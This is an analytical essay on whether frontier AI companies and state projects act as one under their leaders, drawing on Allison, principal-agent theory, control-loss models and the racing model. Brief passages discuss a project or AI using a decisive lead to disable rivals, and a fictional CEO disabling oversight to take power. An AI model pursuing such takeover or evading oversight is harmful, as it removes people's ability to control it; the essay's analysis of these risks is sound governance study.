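# How far organisations developing advanced AI act as one under their leaders

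## What it means for an organisation to act as one

People often describe a company or government as if it were a single person. A newspaper might report that a company "has decided to wait" or that a ministry "wants" a new programme, as if thousands of people shared one set of goals and beliefs. Political scientists call an organisation treated this way a unitary actor. The description is never literally true, but it can still help explain and predict what an organisation does, provided that its actions follow its leadership's decisions. Cohesion is the degree to which they do. Leadership here means the people with the formal right to set the direction, who are the board and chief executive in a company and the responsible officials in a state project. Cohesion matters a good deal in frontier AI projects, the companies and state programmes that build AI systems among the most capable of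 their time, because many hopes and fears about these projects depend on whether a decision at the top changes what happens below.

A training run is the long computation, on a cluster of perhaps tens of thousands of chips, that produces an AI model. If the chief executive orders a run stopped, she depends on other people to carry out the order. The head of research has to pass it on without softening it. The manager of the training team has to decide what it covers, such as whether it includes a smaller experiment that continues from last week's saved copy of the model. An engineer with the right credentials has to halt the jobs and cancel the automatic restart. Whoever allocates the cluster has to keep the free chips from going to a nearly identical run under another name, and security staff may have to lock the saved copies. Product managers have to tell customers that the model will be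 late. Finally, somebody has to check the logs and report truthfully that the run has stopped.

When all this goes well, it is easy to confuse agreement with the leaders' goals, obedience to their order, and a combined result that matches their decision. Staff may agree that the run is dangerous, or they may think the order foolish and obey it anyway, and the result may match the decision in either case. Agreement does not guarantee that result. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, the political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992) consider officials who have the same objectives and reason perfectly, but who each see a different part of the situation through unreliable signals. Somebody still has to work out who should tell what to whom. Obedience does not guarantee the result either, since everyone may do exactly as the order requires while the run restarts automatically at midnight. The result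 can also match the decision without the leadership having caused it, for example if a power failure stops the run before the order reaches anyone.

Cohesion concerns the result, but a single match between decision and conduct proves little, as the power failure shows. A better test is whether conduct would change if the leadership changed its decision, and how faithfully and how soon. This distinguishes obedience from cases where leaders order only what their staff already intend to do. The answer can be partial. If the chips fall idle within the hour but a close copy of the run begins a month later, the organisation responded quickly but not very faithfully. The answer may also differ between matters in the same company in the same week. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened under another decision, so the most informative evidence comes from occasions when leaders reversed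 themselves or ordered something unwelcome.

### The parts of a frontier AI project

AI companies differ in legal form, but most have the same main parts. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Its members meet from time to time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee. They usually want the company to stay solvent, obey the law and keep to its public mission if it has one. The executives run the company day to day and control appointments and budgets. They give much of their attention to capital, staff and the company's position against its rivals.

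Below the leaders, researchers want computing power, freedom to choose their problems and credit for what they find. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and they want time to do this before a release and some authority to delay it. Product teams want dates they can rely on and a model cheap enough to run. Security staff want as few colleagues as possible to have access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which puts them at odds with researchers who want to work with the weights freely. Investors want growth and a return, and they have the most leverage when the company needs its next round of money. Government customers want dependable service on secure systems, sometimes for uses that part of the staff dislikes. In a state-directed project the government also sets the goals, whether it owns the project or works through contractors.

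These tendencies come with people's positions, and some individuals do not follow them. But they are enough to show why the order to stop affects teams differently. A safety team gets what it asked for, a research team loses months of results, and a product team is left with a promise it cannot keep.

An organisation chart is a poor guide to how much power each person has. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025, a venture capitalist argued that the technical staff of AI laboratories may hold more power than the executives, because so few people can do the work and losing them could be fatal to a company. The essay reports one technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though it grants that the number had since grown. It also concedes that leaders control the budgets, which can reach billions of dollars for a single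 model, and that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone. How much executives need their technical staff depends on the order they give. They can end a training run by taking away its chips, with little help from the people who designed it, but they need those people to start a difficult run or do it well.

### The problem of delegation

Leaders have to delegate tasks they cannot do themselves. Economists call the person who delegates the principal and the person who carries out the task the agent. "Subordinate" is a safer word than "agent" now that "AI agent" means an AI system that carries out long tasks with tools. Delegation is difficult because the subordinate has information that the principal lacks, such as how long the work really takes or how far to trust a test. The principal also cannot observe some of what the subordinate does, such as whether they look hard or casually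 for a fault.

Rewards solve this only in part. Suppose that leaders ask a team to test a model carefully before release. Careful testing takes effort that the team values at *c*, and raises the chance of a good outcome that the leaders can see, say six months without a scandal, from *q* to *p*. A bonus *b* for that outcome makes careful testing worth the team's while only if *b*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *c*. But most carelessly tested models cause no scandal in six months, so *q* is high. If careful testing raises the chance from 90 to 95 per cent, the bonus has to be at least twenty times *c*, and the company would pay it nine times in ten to a team that had hardly tested at all.

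The principal can instead watch more closely, which takes up the time that delegation was meant to save, or pick subordinates who want the same thing. Neither remedy fully solves the problem. A team that shares all its leaders' goals may still believe its tests are good enough when the leaders would disagree if they saw them. Each subordinate also delegates in turn, so every level adds to control loss, the part of a leader's intention that weakens or changes on the way down.

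### Allison's three models of government action

The political scientist Graham Allison gave the standard account of how to explain a government's actions without treating it as a single actor. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), he observed that analysts who disagree about nearly everything in foreign policy explain events in the same way, by saying that the nation had a goal and the act was a reasonable means to it. He thought this shorthand was useful but hid what a government is made of. He compared it to watching a game of chess on a screen without seeing the players. A viewer will assume there is one player with one plan. After several games, the moves might suggest a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several people with different aims who bargain over every move.

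Suppose an AI company releases a new model nine days after a rival's. The model's main advance is in long, unsupervised tasks, yet the company's safety report deals mostly with short conversations. Government customers get the full model immediately, while the public gets a version with the longest tasks switched off. Why did the company make this release, in this form?

The *rational-actor* model treats the company as one decision-maker that compares the alternatives and picks the one whose consequences it ranks highest. The analyst infers the purpose from the act and treats every detail as evidence of strategy. The analyst would take the nine days as a sign that the company wanted to deny its rival a lead, the restriction as a sign that it judged the risk to its reputation greater than the lost sales, and the thin report as a sign that it saw little danger in long tasks or preferred not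 to draw attention to it. The model also predicts that adding to an option's disadvantages makes the company less likely to choose it.

The *organisational* model explains the same details by routine. Large numbers of people can act together only by following procedures they have rehearsed. On this view, the release date was the next slot in a calendar that the product group drew up in the spring. The safety report covers conversations because the safety team ran the tests it had built for the previous AI model. Government customers came first because their contracts have a separate delivery process. The best forecast of what an organisation will do tomorrow is therefore what it is doing today, and its leaders, in Allison's phrase, "can substantially disturb, but not substantially control" it. Routines also limit leaders' options. Allison writes that Tsar Nicholas could order only full mobilisation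 or none in 1914, because the Russian army had no procedure for a partial one. Similarly, an AI executive who asks to release a system only to hospitals may find that nobody has built a way to do it.

The third model, *bureaucratic politics*, treats the people at the top as several players with unequal power and different responsibilities. The head of product wanted the whole model out at once, the head of safety wanted two more months, and the executive in charge of government sales had already promised a date. They compromised by switching off the long tasks for the public, which was perhaps nobody's first choice. Allison's maxim for this model is that where you stand depends on where you sit. He adds that a leader often has to leave a decision vague to win a coalition, so that people can support slightly different things for different reasons, but those who must enforce the decision need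 it to be clear. If the executives agreed on "release with appropriate safeguards", a team that stalls is hard to catch, and an outsider applying the test of cohesion will struggle to say what faithful conduct would have been.

The models imply different results for that test. A rational actor changes its conduct as soon as it changes its decision. An organisation that runs on routines changes quickly if it has a procedure ready, and otherwise slowly and in minor ways. Under bureaucratic politics, the result depends on whether a coalition supports the new decision.

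Allison wrote about governments, but his organisational model applies readily to companies, since he took much of it from Richard Cyert and James March's theory of how business firms behave. Allison and Philip Zelikow, his co-author on a later edition of the book that grew out of the paper, also think the analysis applies inside individual organisations such as armed forces, according to the review in Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*. The bargaining model needs more caution when applied to companies, because a chief executive who sets pay and can dismiss department heads has rather more control over the rewards and punishments that matter to staff than the very limited control Allison says an American president has over those that matter to officials.

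### What survives the objections

In a sharp early critique, *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) argued that the scheme underrated leaders even in government. The president picks most of the important players and decides who gets to speak to him, and a department's budget and morale depend partly on his favour, so the heads of departments do not bargain as independent powers. Nor do they always take the position their department would be expected to favour. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defence argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's position. Krasner added that routine cannot explain abrupt change such as Richard Nixon's visit to China. Where departments do make policy on their own, he attributes it to the president not paying attention. Applied to the imagined release, his argument is that if the chief executive appointed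 the heads of product and safety and let their compromise stand, then the chief executive chose it.

He also worried, on moral grounds, that if nobody can control the machine, nobody is to blame for what it does, and leaders may find it convenient to seem ineffectual. That is a good reason to discount an executive's testimony that she lost control of events.

Bendor and Hammond criticised the logic of Allison's models. They sorted theories of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. The organisational and bargaining models, supposedly distinct, could both fall into the same category, with many imperfectly rational people who have conflicting goals and incomplete information. They also found Allison's rational-actor model far too simple. It mostly assumes a single goal at a single moment, with no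 uncertainty and no proper account of how rivals will respond, so its failure to explain an event is only weak evidence against unitary actors in general. A perfectly unified company may pursue several goals at once and settle on a release that looks like a compromise between departments. It may even be unpredictable on purpose, so erratic behaviour is weak evidence that an organisation is divided. In one game that Bendor and Hammond construct, a state chooses whether to inspect and a rival chooses whether to install weapons. Neither side has a fixed choice it would want to keep once the other knew it, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with certain probabilities.

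They also deny that simple routines make organisations predictable. For example, suppose each year's value is 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous year's value. Starting from 0.4, the values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and so on, and they never settle down, though nothing in the rule is random. Chess also has only a handful of rules, but more possible games than anyone could play.

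An organisation can also be more reliable than its members. If *n* teams work independently on the same component, each with a chance *p* of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so four teams at 60 per cent give about 97 per cent. But having many independent teams may also make an organisation worse at preventing something from being built, because one team that ignores a ban is enough to defeat it. With ten independent teams, each 5 per cent likely to ignore the ban, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent.

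In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, the historian Barton Bernstein judged that some of the first edition's conceptual problems remained. Allison's scheme fails as a general law that leaders do not control their organisations, but it holds up better as a list of rival explanations to try on the same event. Krasner, though a critic, found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out policy than on how they choose it, because in the Cuban missile crisis a president who gave almost all his time to one operation still had exceptional difficulty controlling it. A leader's attention may therefore determine what an organisation decides without ensuring that its people carry out the decision. A chief executive who wants a training run stopped can probably make that the company's decision, but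 whether every copy of the run stops is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

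## Where arguments about advanced AI assume a single actor

Writers on advanced AI often don't ask whether people carry out their leaders' decisions. They are mostly interested in what happens between projects, or between a project and the rest of the world, so they write about "the project" that leads, waits or takes a risk. This shorthand is often harmless, but some arguments depend on the project acting as one, and several of the writers who use the shorthand also give reasons to doubt that it does.

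### A project far ahead of its rivals

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) asks whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate the world completely, a lead he calls a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, which is far beyond human ability. In one of his examples this takes a year. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, and the AI does most of it for the last three. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its closest rival's AI began doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom concludes that the leading project would have a decisive strategic advantage and could make its control permanent by disabling the other projects.

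The example treats the project as a single actor that can use all three months of its lead. In practice, someone has to notice how large the lead is, the leadership has to agree on what to do with it, and the staff have to do it before the rival catches up. A company whose executives argue for ten weeks has the same technical lead but much less time to use it.

Bostrom is more careful about human organisations. Large ones gain from their size but lose from bureaucratic inefficiency and the problems of delegation, including the difficulty of keeping secrets. He expects these losses to limit an AI project for as long as people run it. An AI system might avoid many of them because its parts need not have preferences of their own, so a competitor would find no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe.

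Bostrom also doubts that a human group with a decisive advantage would necessarily use it. People often settle for what is good enough, refuse some acts on principle, or hesitate to act irreversibly when they cannot foresee the result. They also have to worry that others in the group will shut them out. Suppose a hundred people are in a position to seize power, and sixty of them could shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do the same again. Any of the hundred might end up on the losing side, so each has a good reason to uphold the existing rules. Bostrom thinks this problem would not arise for an AI that is a single unified agent.

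Bostrom's argument therefore assumes more cohesion at some stages than at others. A quarrelsome laboratory can still be the first to build a superintelligence, but dictating the future afterwards requires much more unity, and Bostrom's best candidate for an actor that unified is the AI. Katja Grace (2014) made a similar point about the atomic bomb in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion from an online reading group on the book. She wrote that the United States might have used its early monopoly to dominate the world, but that any small group inside the effort would have found it hard to do so.

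### One national project

Some writers expect a government to bring the leading AI companies together, or propose that it should. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI company researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that start-ups cannot protect their secrets from foreign spies, that competition may keep them from slowing down when they should, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

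Aschenbrenner assumes a single actor when he writes of a "sane chain of command". He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when safety measurements look ambiguous and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model. Separate companies would have to coordinate a delay, whereas the leaders of a merged project could order one. The merger would change who gives the order, but the project would still include researchers who want to continue, managers who promised results and teams that until recently belonged to competing companies. Aschenbrenner also expects something closer to defence contracting than to outright nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government. In that case, many of the staff would answer to both an employer and a ministry.

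He admits much of this. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided. He asks how the project should be organised and complains that hardly anyone has tried to work it out. He also thinks the companies' internal controls are so weak that an employee could go rogue without anyone noticing. His trust in government depends partly on disobedience, since one of the safeguards he lists is that generals refuse illegal orders. He wants an organisation whose members obey their leaders except when they should not, and a chain of command is not enough to produce that.

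Aschenbrenner's forecast also treats the state as a single actor, which he expects to overcome its inaction and take charge. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his dated predictions, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued instead that telling a story about a nation defending itself makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If officials come to believe that the state must act as one, they may build the centralised project that the story predicted, and they could still be wrong about how well it would obey them.

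*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal from the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes the organisation of such a project in much more detail. A major training run would need approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different concern, such as strategy, security or control of the AI. A full-time official for AI control would report directly to the project's leadership and have some authority over development. The project would need the ability to halt if security failed, if controlling the AI looked too difficult or if oversight was breaking down, and its designers would have to build these checks well before anyone needed them. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, the proposal argues that some decisions have to be delegated for speed, so the designers must settle in advance which ones a few people can make on the spot.

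Gladstone's plan also has overseers talk directly to researchers. Gladstone reports that dozens of people in companies and in government complained to it privately that company policy teams filter what officials hear. It therefore wants legal protection for researchers whose assessments differ from their managers', and a duty to report problems. Because the interviewees are anonymous, outsiders cannot check how common the filtering is. The remedies also have drawbacks, since each extra signature takes time and each extra person who knows about a decision could leak it. Still, the plan is based on the view that even a project with one leader has to work to become cohesive and accept drawbacks to do so.

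### Whether one project would stop racing

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, weighs the case for centralisation. They describe and draw it as mushing several blobs into one. Centralisation would reduce competition between Western projects, perhaps give spies less to attack, and concentrate power. They think it very unclear whether this would be good overall, but their best guess is that it would be bad, because too few people would end up with too much power.

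Hadshar and Davidson mostly treat a centralised AI project as a single actor, but in places they consider how it might work internally. They note that there could still be "some racing between teams" within a single project. If two former rivals each hope that the project will adopt their own model, they may keep racing after the merger. Hadshar and Davidson also expect a centralised project to be more bureaucratic, which could slow it down. They add that a large project may be harder to secure than several smaller ones, since the opportunities for theft grow with the number of people and buildings.

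Their treatment of a pause relies more on the single-actor simplification. They reason that a larger American lead over China would leave more time to slow down when AI first becomes dangerous enough to threaten humanity. They doubt that the lead would be used this way, because a government that centralised AI to beat China might find it politically hard to stop. This doubt concerns whether leaders would decide to pause, but it is also uncertain whether the project's teams would carry out that decision.

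In Hadshar and Davidson's argument, centralisation reduces racing most if the project's teams do what the leadership tells them. But a leadership with such control is also better placed to ignore the outside checks that Hadshar and Davidson want to place on it. Division inside the project is not a dependable safeguard either. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, secrecy has left teams hardly talking to each other while the chief executive disables oversight.

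Forethought's working note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. It argues that if the builders align the AI to the project's governing board, and rapid self-improvement follows, the project controls whatever happens next. This requires that the board control the project, which the note doubts in the case of a private company, because a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or begin to ignore it. The note favours a project run by several democratic governments, partly because if one of them became authoritarian, the others could resist. They could do so only if the project did not simply follow whoever was in charge of it at the time.

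### The racing model

The case for merging projects also has a mathematical version. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI is a success with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

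A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two balance when

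*s* = μ/(*en*),

as long as that is below 1. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which increases with the number of teams and with enmity. It decreases with μ, because cutting corners gains little when capability matters more.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake the leader, the second team would need a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. When the leader's level is Δ/*e*, the second team gains nothing by taking that much risk, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The leader therefore takes more risk when its lead is narrow.

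With μ = 1.8, the formulas for these cases give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 23% | 25% |

Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. More teams usually bring more risk, but a larger field can be slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Even so, the paper recommends that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge into joint projects.

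Each team in the model has one capability, one set of values and one level of safety. A team always achieves the level of safety it chooses. The authors mention in a note that one could add uncertainty about the safety levels, but they do not consider a team whose members depart from its choice.

### A divided team in the race

This illustration extends the model and is not part of the paper. Suppose two teams have enmity 1, μ = 1.8 and no information about capabilities. The leaders of each choose *s* = 1.8/2 = 0.9 and accept a one in ten chance of disaster. In one team, safety depends on three subunits. The training subunit has to respect the agreed limits, the testing subunit has to run all its tests, and the security subunit has to keep the system contained. Each independently keeps to the leaders' standard with probability 0.9, and a lapse by any of them is enough to cause a disaster.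 The actual level of safety is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If this team wins, the chance of disaster is about 27 per cent instead of 10, although its leaders did not change their decision.

The realised level depends on how far the three subunits' lapses overlap. It stays at 0.9 if all three always lapse at the same time, and falls to 0.7 if no two lapses coincide. Leaders who know about the problem can correct for it by demanding about 0.965 from each subunit, but those who don't know will promise 0.9 in good faith.

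The reason for the lapses also matters. If the subunits are careless, the project has given up speed for a level of safety it did not get. If they disobey and cut corners to go faster, the project's score rises by 0.17. Against a disciplined rival at 0.9, its chance of winning then goes up from 50 to about 59 per cent, and the chance that the race ends in disaster doubles to about 20 per cent.

The same formulas can be applied to the remark that teams may go on racing inside a merged project. Suppose that five companies with enmity 1 merge, but become five divisions that compete to have their model chosen. If nobody knows any capabilities, the chance of disaster before the merger is 64 per cent. If working for the same project halves their enmity, the chance falls to 28 per cent, and enmity has to drop to 0.36 before the divisions choose complete safety. But divisions of the same project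 would probably know one another's capabilities. With all capabilities known and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 49 per cent. The merger still reduces the risk, but by much less than if the five competitors had become one actor. A strong head of the project could reduce it further by imposing a level of safety on all five divisions, provided that they kept to it.

### When the simplification is justified

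A more realistic model of a company is not always more useful, because internal differences may cancel out. If a hundred teams of equal size each miss their spending plan by around 20 per cent, some over and some under, and their errors are independent, the company will miss its plan by only about 2 per cent, so someone forecasting its spending can ignore the teams. This works because the company's spending is the sum of its teams' spending, so an overspend offsets an underspend. But an unusually careful testing team does not offset a security team that leaves the model's weights exposed.

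A better defence is that competition disciplines organisations whatever goes on inside them. Milton Friedman gave the classic version for firms in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry, though he has not. Firms likewise behave as if they were maximising their returns, whether their managers calculate, quarrel or follow habit, because firms that stray too far from doing so tend to go out of business.

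Kenneth Waltz used a similar argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He knew that states are not unitary actors, but he treated them as if they were, with survival as their minimum aim. States cannot rely on a higher authority for protection, so those that defend themselves badly suffer, and others imitate the ones that do well. Waltz thought this explained why balances of power keep forming, but he did not claim it explained why a particular government made a particular decision.

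This defence supports much of the reasoning about AI races. A company that falls far behind loses customers, investors and researchers, so one can expect frontier companies to respond to a rival's advance whatever their departments would prefer. For similar reasons, one can expect a company to face pressure to weaken a safety measure that makes it lose its lead, and to train smaller models if chips become scarce. The racing model's claims about direction, such as that greater enmity brings greater risk, are of this kind, and can hold even if every team is divided, as long as the divisions do not change with the amount of competition.

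The argument from selection gives much less support to claims about precise levels or single events. Selection needs many competitors, repeated trials and reasonably quick punishment for failure. But there are only a handful of frontier AI projects, investors may fund one through years of losses, and the most important decision may come only once. Competition also rewards whatever wins, which in the racing model includes cutting corners on safety. It may make a company very good at meeting its release dates without improving its control over how thoroughly its staff test its systems. Danger may focus leaders' attention, but it did not give President Kennedy easy control of the military operation during the Cuban missile crisis.

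The defence fails most clearly when a company promises to pause. Rivals cannot rely on the promise merely because the leaders mean it, since a single team can break it by resuming the work, and every team has a new chance to do so each month. If five teams each have an independent 1 per cent chance of resuming in any month, the probability that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent.

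Assuming a single actor may still be sensible for some kinds of planning. A government that fears a company might seize power can prudently assume that the staff will follow their leaders, because overestimating their unity will only make it take too many precautions. But if the government relies on that company to pause, the same mistake leaves it unprepared for staff who keep working. The number of people who must cooperate also depends on how the company arranges the pause. A few people can stop large training runs by taking away the chips, but nearly everyone has to cooperate if the pause forbids work that a researcher can try on a few spare chips.

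## How leaders' orders change as they pass down

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company decides that the company must not release a new model until it is confident the model will not help people break into computer systems. The head of research tells the director of safety to test the model's hacking ability before the release date. The director asks a manager for results by the end of next week. The manager has no time to design new tests, so he tells a team leader to use the ones from the last release. The team leader asks an engineer to run each test once. Four tests keep crashing, and the engineer leaves them out.

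The order passed down through five steps, and nobody disobeyed it. Each person made it specific enough for the next to act on, which is a large part of a manager's job. But the chief executive had wanted confidence, and the order led only to most of some old tests being run once.

### The arithmetic of control loss

The economist Gordon Tullock called one cause of control loss "whispering down the lane", after the children's game. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he argued that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also with the complexity of the message. Honest misunderstanding is enough to produce them. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs described another cause. Officials have to turn general orders into specific ones, and they use some of the discretion this gives them for their own ends. Downs called the result a leakage of authority.

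Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) models the loss of control as orders pass down a hierarchy. In the model, each subordinate satisfies a fraction *a*, between 0 and 1, of what their superior intends, so the fraction left after *n* steps is *a*ⁿ. If *a* is 0.9, the fraction of the chief executive's intentions that is satisfied falls to 0.81 after two steps and about 0.59 after five.

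Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how his explanation works. Suppose that every manager has five subordinates and that only the people at the bottom produce anything. Each new level then multiplies the number of producers by 5 but their useful output by only 5*a*. Suppose also that a producer who did exactly what the leaders wanted would earn the firm 1.5 times what he costs, including his share of the managers' pay. Profit is then highest with three steps and 125 producers if *a* is 0.9, and with seven steps and about 78,000 producers if *a* is 0.95. A small improvement at each step therefore greatly increases the size of organisation that leaders can usefully direct.

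Nobody has a unit for measuring intentions, so *a* is an aid to reasoning that an auditor could not look up. A tall hierarchy also does not always weaken control. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) showed that the effect depends on how superiors check the work. If employees know when they are being watched, they can work hard only at those times, and the losses may limit how large the firm can grow. If they cannot tell, they have a reason to work steadily, and the number of levels does not limit the firm's size. An AI company can make unannounced checks on its computing cluster, where logs record which jobs ran and for how long, but it is harder to check how carefully somebody read a test result.

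### When the losses are connected

How much of an order survives depends on whether people at different levels drop the same requirements, just as overlap mattered for the three subunits' lapses in the racing example. The formula *a*ⁿ applies when what people drop at one level is unrelated to what they drop at the next. If each of five people ignores ten of an order's 100 requirements, about 59 survive when they choose at random, 90 when they all ignore the same ten, and 50 when no two ignore the same one.

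The company with 90 requirements left may still be in more trouble than the company with 59. When five people all drop the same ten requirements, they probably have a common reason, such as that those ten burden them the most. The economist Albert Breton argued that officials withhold or alter commands so that their superiors will think well of them. If an AI company's leaders judge every manager by whether models come out on time, every manager has a reason to drop the slowest tests. The company could then carry out 90 per cent of an order about testing and still miss the tests that mattered.

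Obedience also varies from one order to another. Suppose half of a chief executive's orders are welcome, and every level carries them out in full. The other half are unwelcome, and every level carries out 80 per cent of what it receives. The average at each step is still 90 per cent, but after five steps the welcome orders are intact while only about 33 per cent is left of the unwelcome ones. The overall average is 66 per cent, which is higher than the 59 per cent that the simple formula gives. A chief executive who looked only at that average would greatly overestimate how much of an unwelcome order would be carried out.

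Leaders can shorten the chain by writing to everyone at once, so that an engineer can compare what the team leader asks for with what the chief executive said. Leaders can also give orders that are hard to alter. "Release on 3 March" means the same thing at every level, unlike "be confident". A third method is to ask for more than they want. If each of five levels cuts the hours of testing by a tenth, a leader who wants 100 hours can ask for about 170. This stops working once staff learn that she exaggerates and begin to cut more.

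The model also leaves out subordinates who do more than anyone asked. In Williamson's formula *a* is never above 1, so the leaders' intention can shrink but not grow as it passes down. But people who want to please a superior sometimes guess what the superior wants and act on it without an order.

### Rewards for what leaders can measure

Staff at the bottom can also receive an order with its meaning intact but neglect it for work that pays better. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a superior can measure only some parts of a job well, a bonus for a measurable part can make overall performance worse, because it draws effort away from the rest.

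Here is a small version of their model with invented numbers. A team puts effort *t* into finishing an AI model quickly and effort *u* into making it safe. Its leaders can easily measure speed but not safety. The team takes equal pride in both, worth 12 to it for each unit of effort. The total cost of its effort, in fatigue and lost leisure, is

½*t*² + ½*u*² + ½*tu*.

Because of the last term, the more effort the team puts into one task, the more costly it finds any extra effort on the other. The leaders now offer a bonus *b* for each unit of effort on speed. The team does best for itself when one more unit of effort on either task would cost exactly what it brings in:

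*t* + ½*u* = 12 + *b*  and  *u* + ½*t* = 12.

The solution is *t* = 8 + 4*b*/3 for speed and *u* = 8 − 2*b*/3 for safety. Without a bonus, the team puts 8 units of effort into each task. With a bonus of 3, it puts 12 into speed and 6 into safety. The team works harder overall and does what the bonus encourages, but puts a quarter less effort into safety. The leaders gain 4 units of effort on speed and lose 2 on safety, so the result is worse for them if they value safety more than twice as much as speed. The same happens if the reward for speed is promotion, praise or more computing time.

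If leaders reward safety as well, they can only reward the signs of it that they see, such as the number of tests a team runs, and the team can raise that number with quick tests that are easy to pass. Holmström and Milgrom showed that leaders may do better to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, which relies on people being willing to do some good work without one. Leaders can also separate the tasks, so that the people whose output is easy to measure do not also do the work that is hard to measure. An AI company does this when it gives testing to a safety team whose pay and prospects do not depend on the release date. The separation cannot be complete, because the engineers who build the model also have to take care as they work.

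In the model, a bonus for speed reduces effort on safety only if the two tasks compete. Good tests may find faults early that would otherwise have delayed the release. In that case the last term in the cost is negative, and a bonus for speed increases the team's effort on safety too. This seems most plausible early in a project. In the last week before a deadline, extra testing usually takes time away from finishing.

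### Preferences, colleagues and supervisors

The reasoning so far has explained employees' conduct mainly by rewards and supervision. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates asked how much these explain about the conduct of public employees in the United States. They combined computer simulations with surveys of federal civil servants and social workers, and with observers' records of police officers on patrol. They distinguished employees who work at a policy from those who shirk, out of laziness or because they disagree with it, and from those who sabotage it by working against it.

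Brehm and Gates found that most of these employees worked hard most of the time and that sabotage was rare. Whether employees wanted to do the work mattered most, and their colleagues' attitudes and example also mattered a good deal. Supervisors had much less influence, partly because they have limited time to divide among many subordinates and, in public service, can only weakly punish those they catch misbehaving. Brehm and Gates concluded that leaders gain more from recruiting people who already want to do the job than from watching employees closely.

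Close supervision can do harm. Akerlof and Kranton (2008) drew on interviews and ethnographies in which workers resented it, made less effort and sometimes spoiled the product. One steel handler, who could not tell his foreman what he thought of him, put dents in the steel. When managers did not monitor workers strictly, groups of workers developed their own norms for how much to produce. In *Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable*, Charness and Levine (2004) found that people thought retaliation at work more acceptable when it took the form of leaving something undone. The survey measured opinions rather than conduct, but it suggests that resentful employees will neglect an order more often than they sabotage it. Neglect is also much harder to tell apart from an honest mistake.

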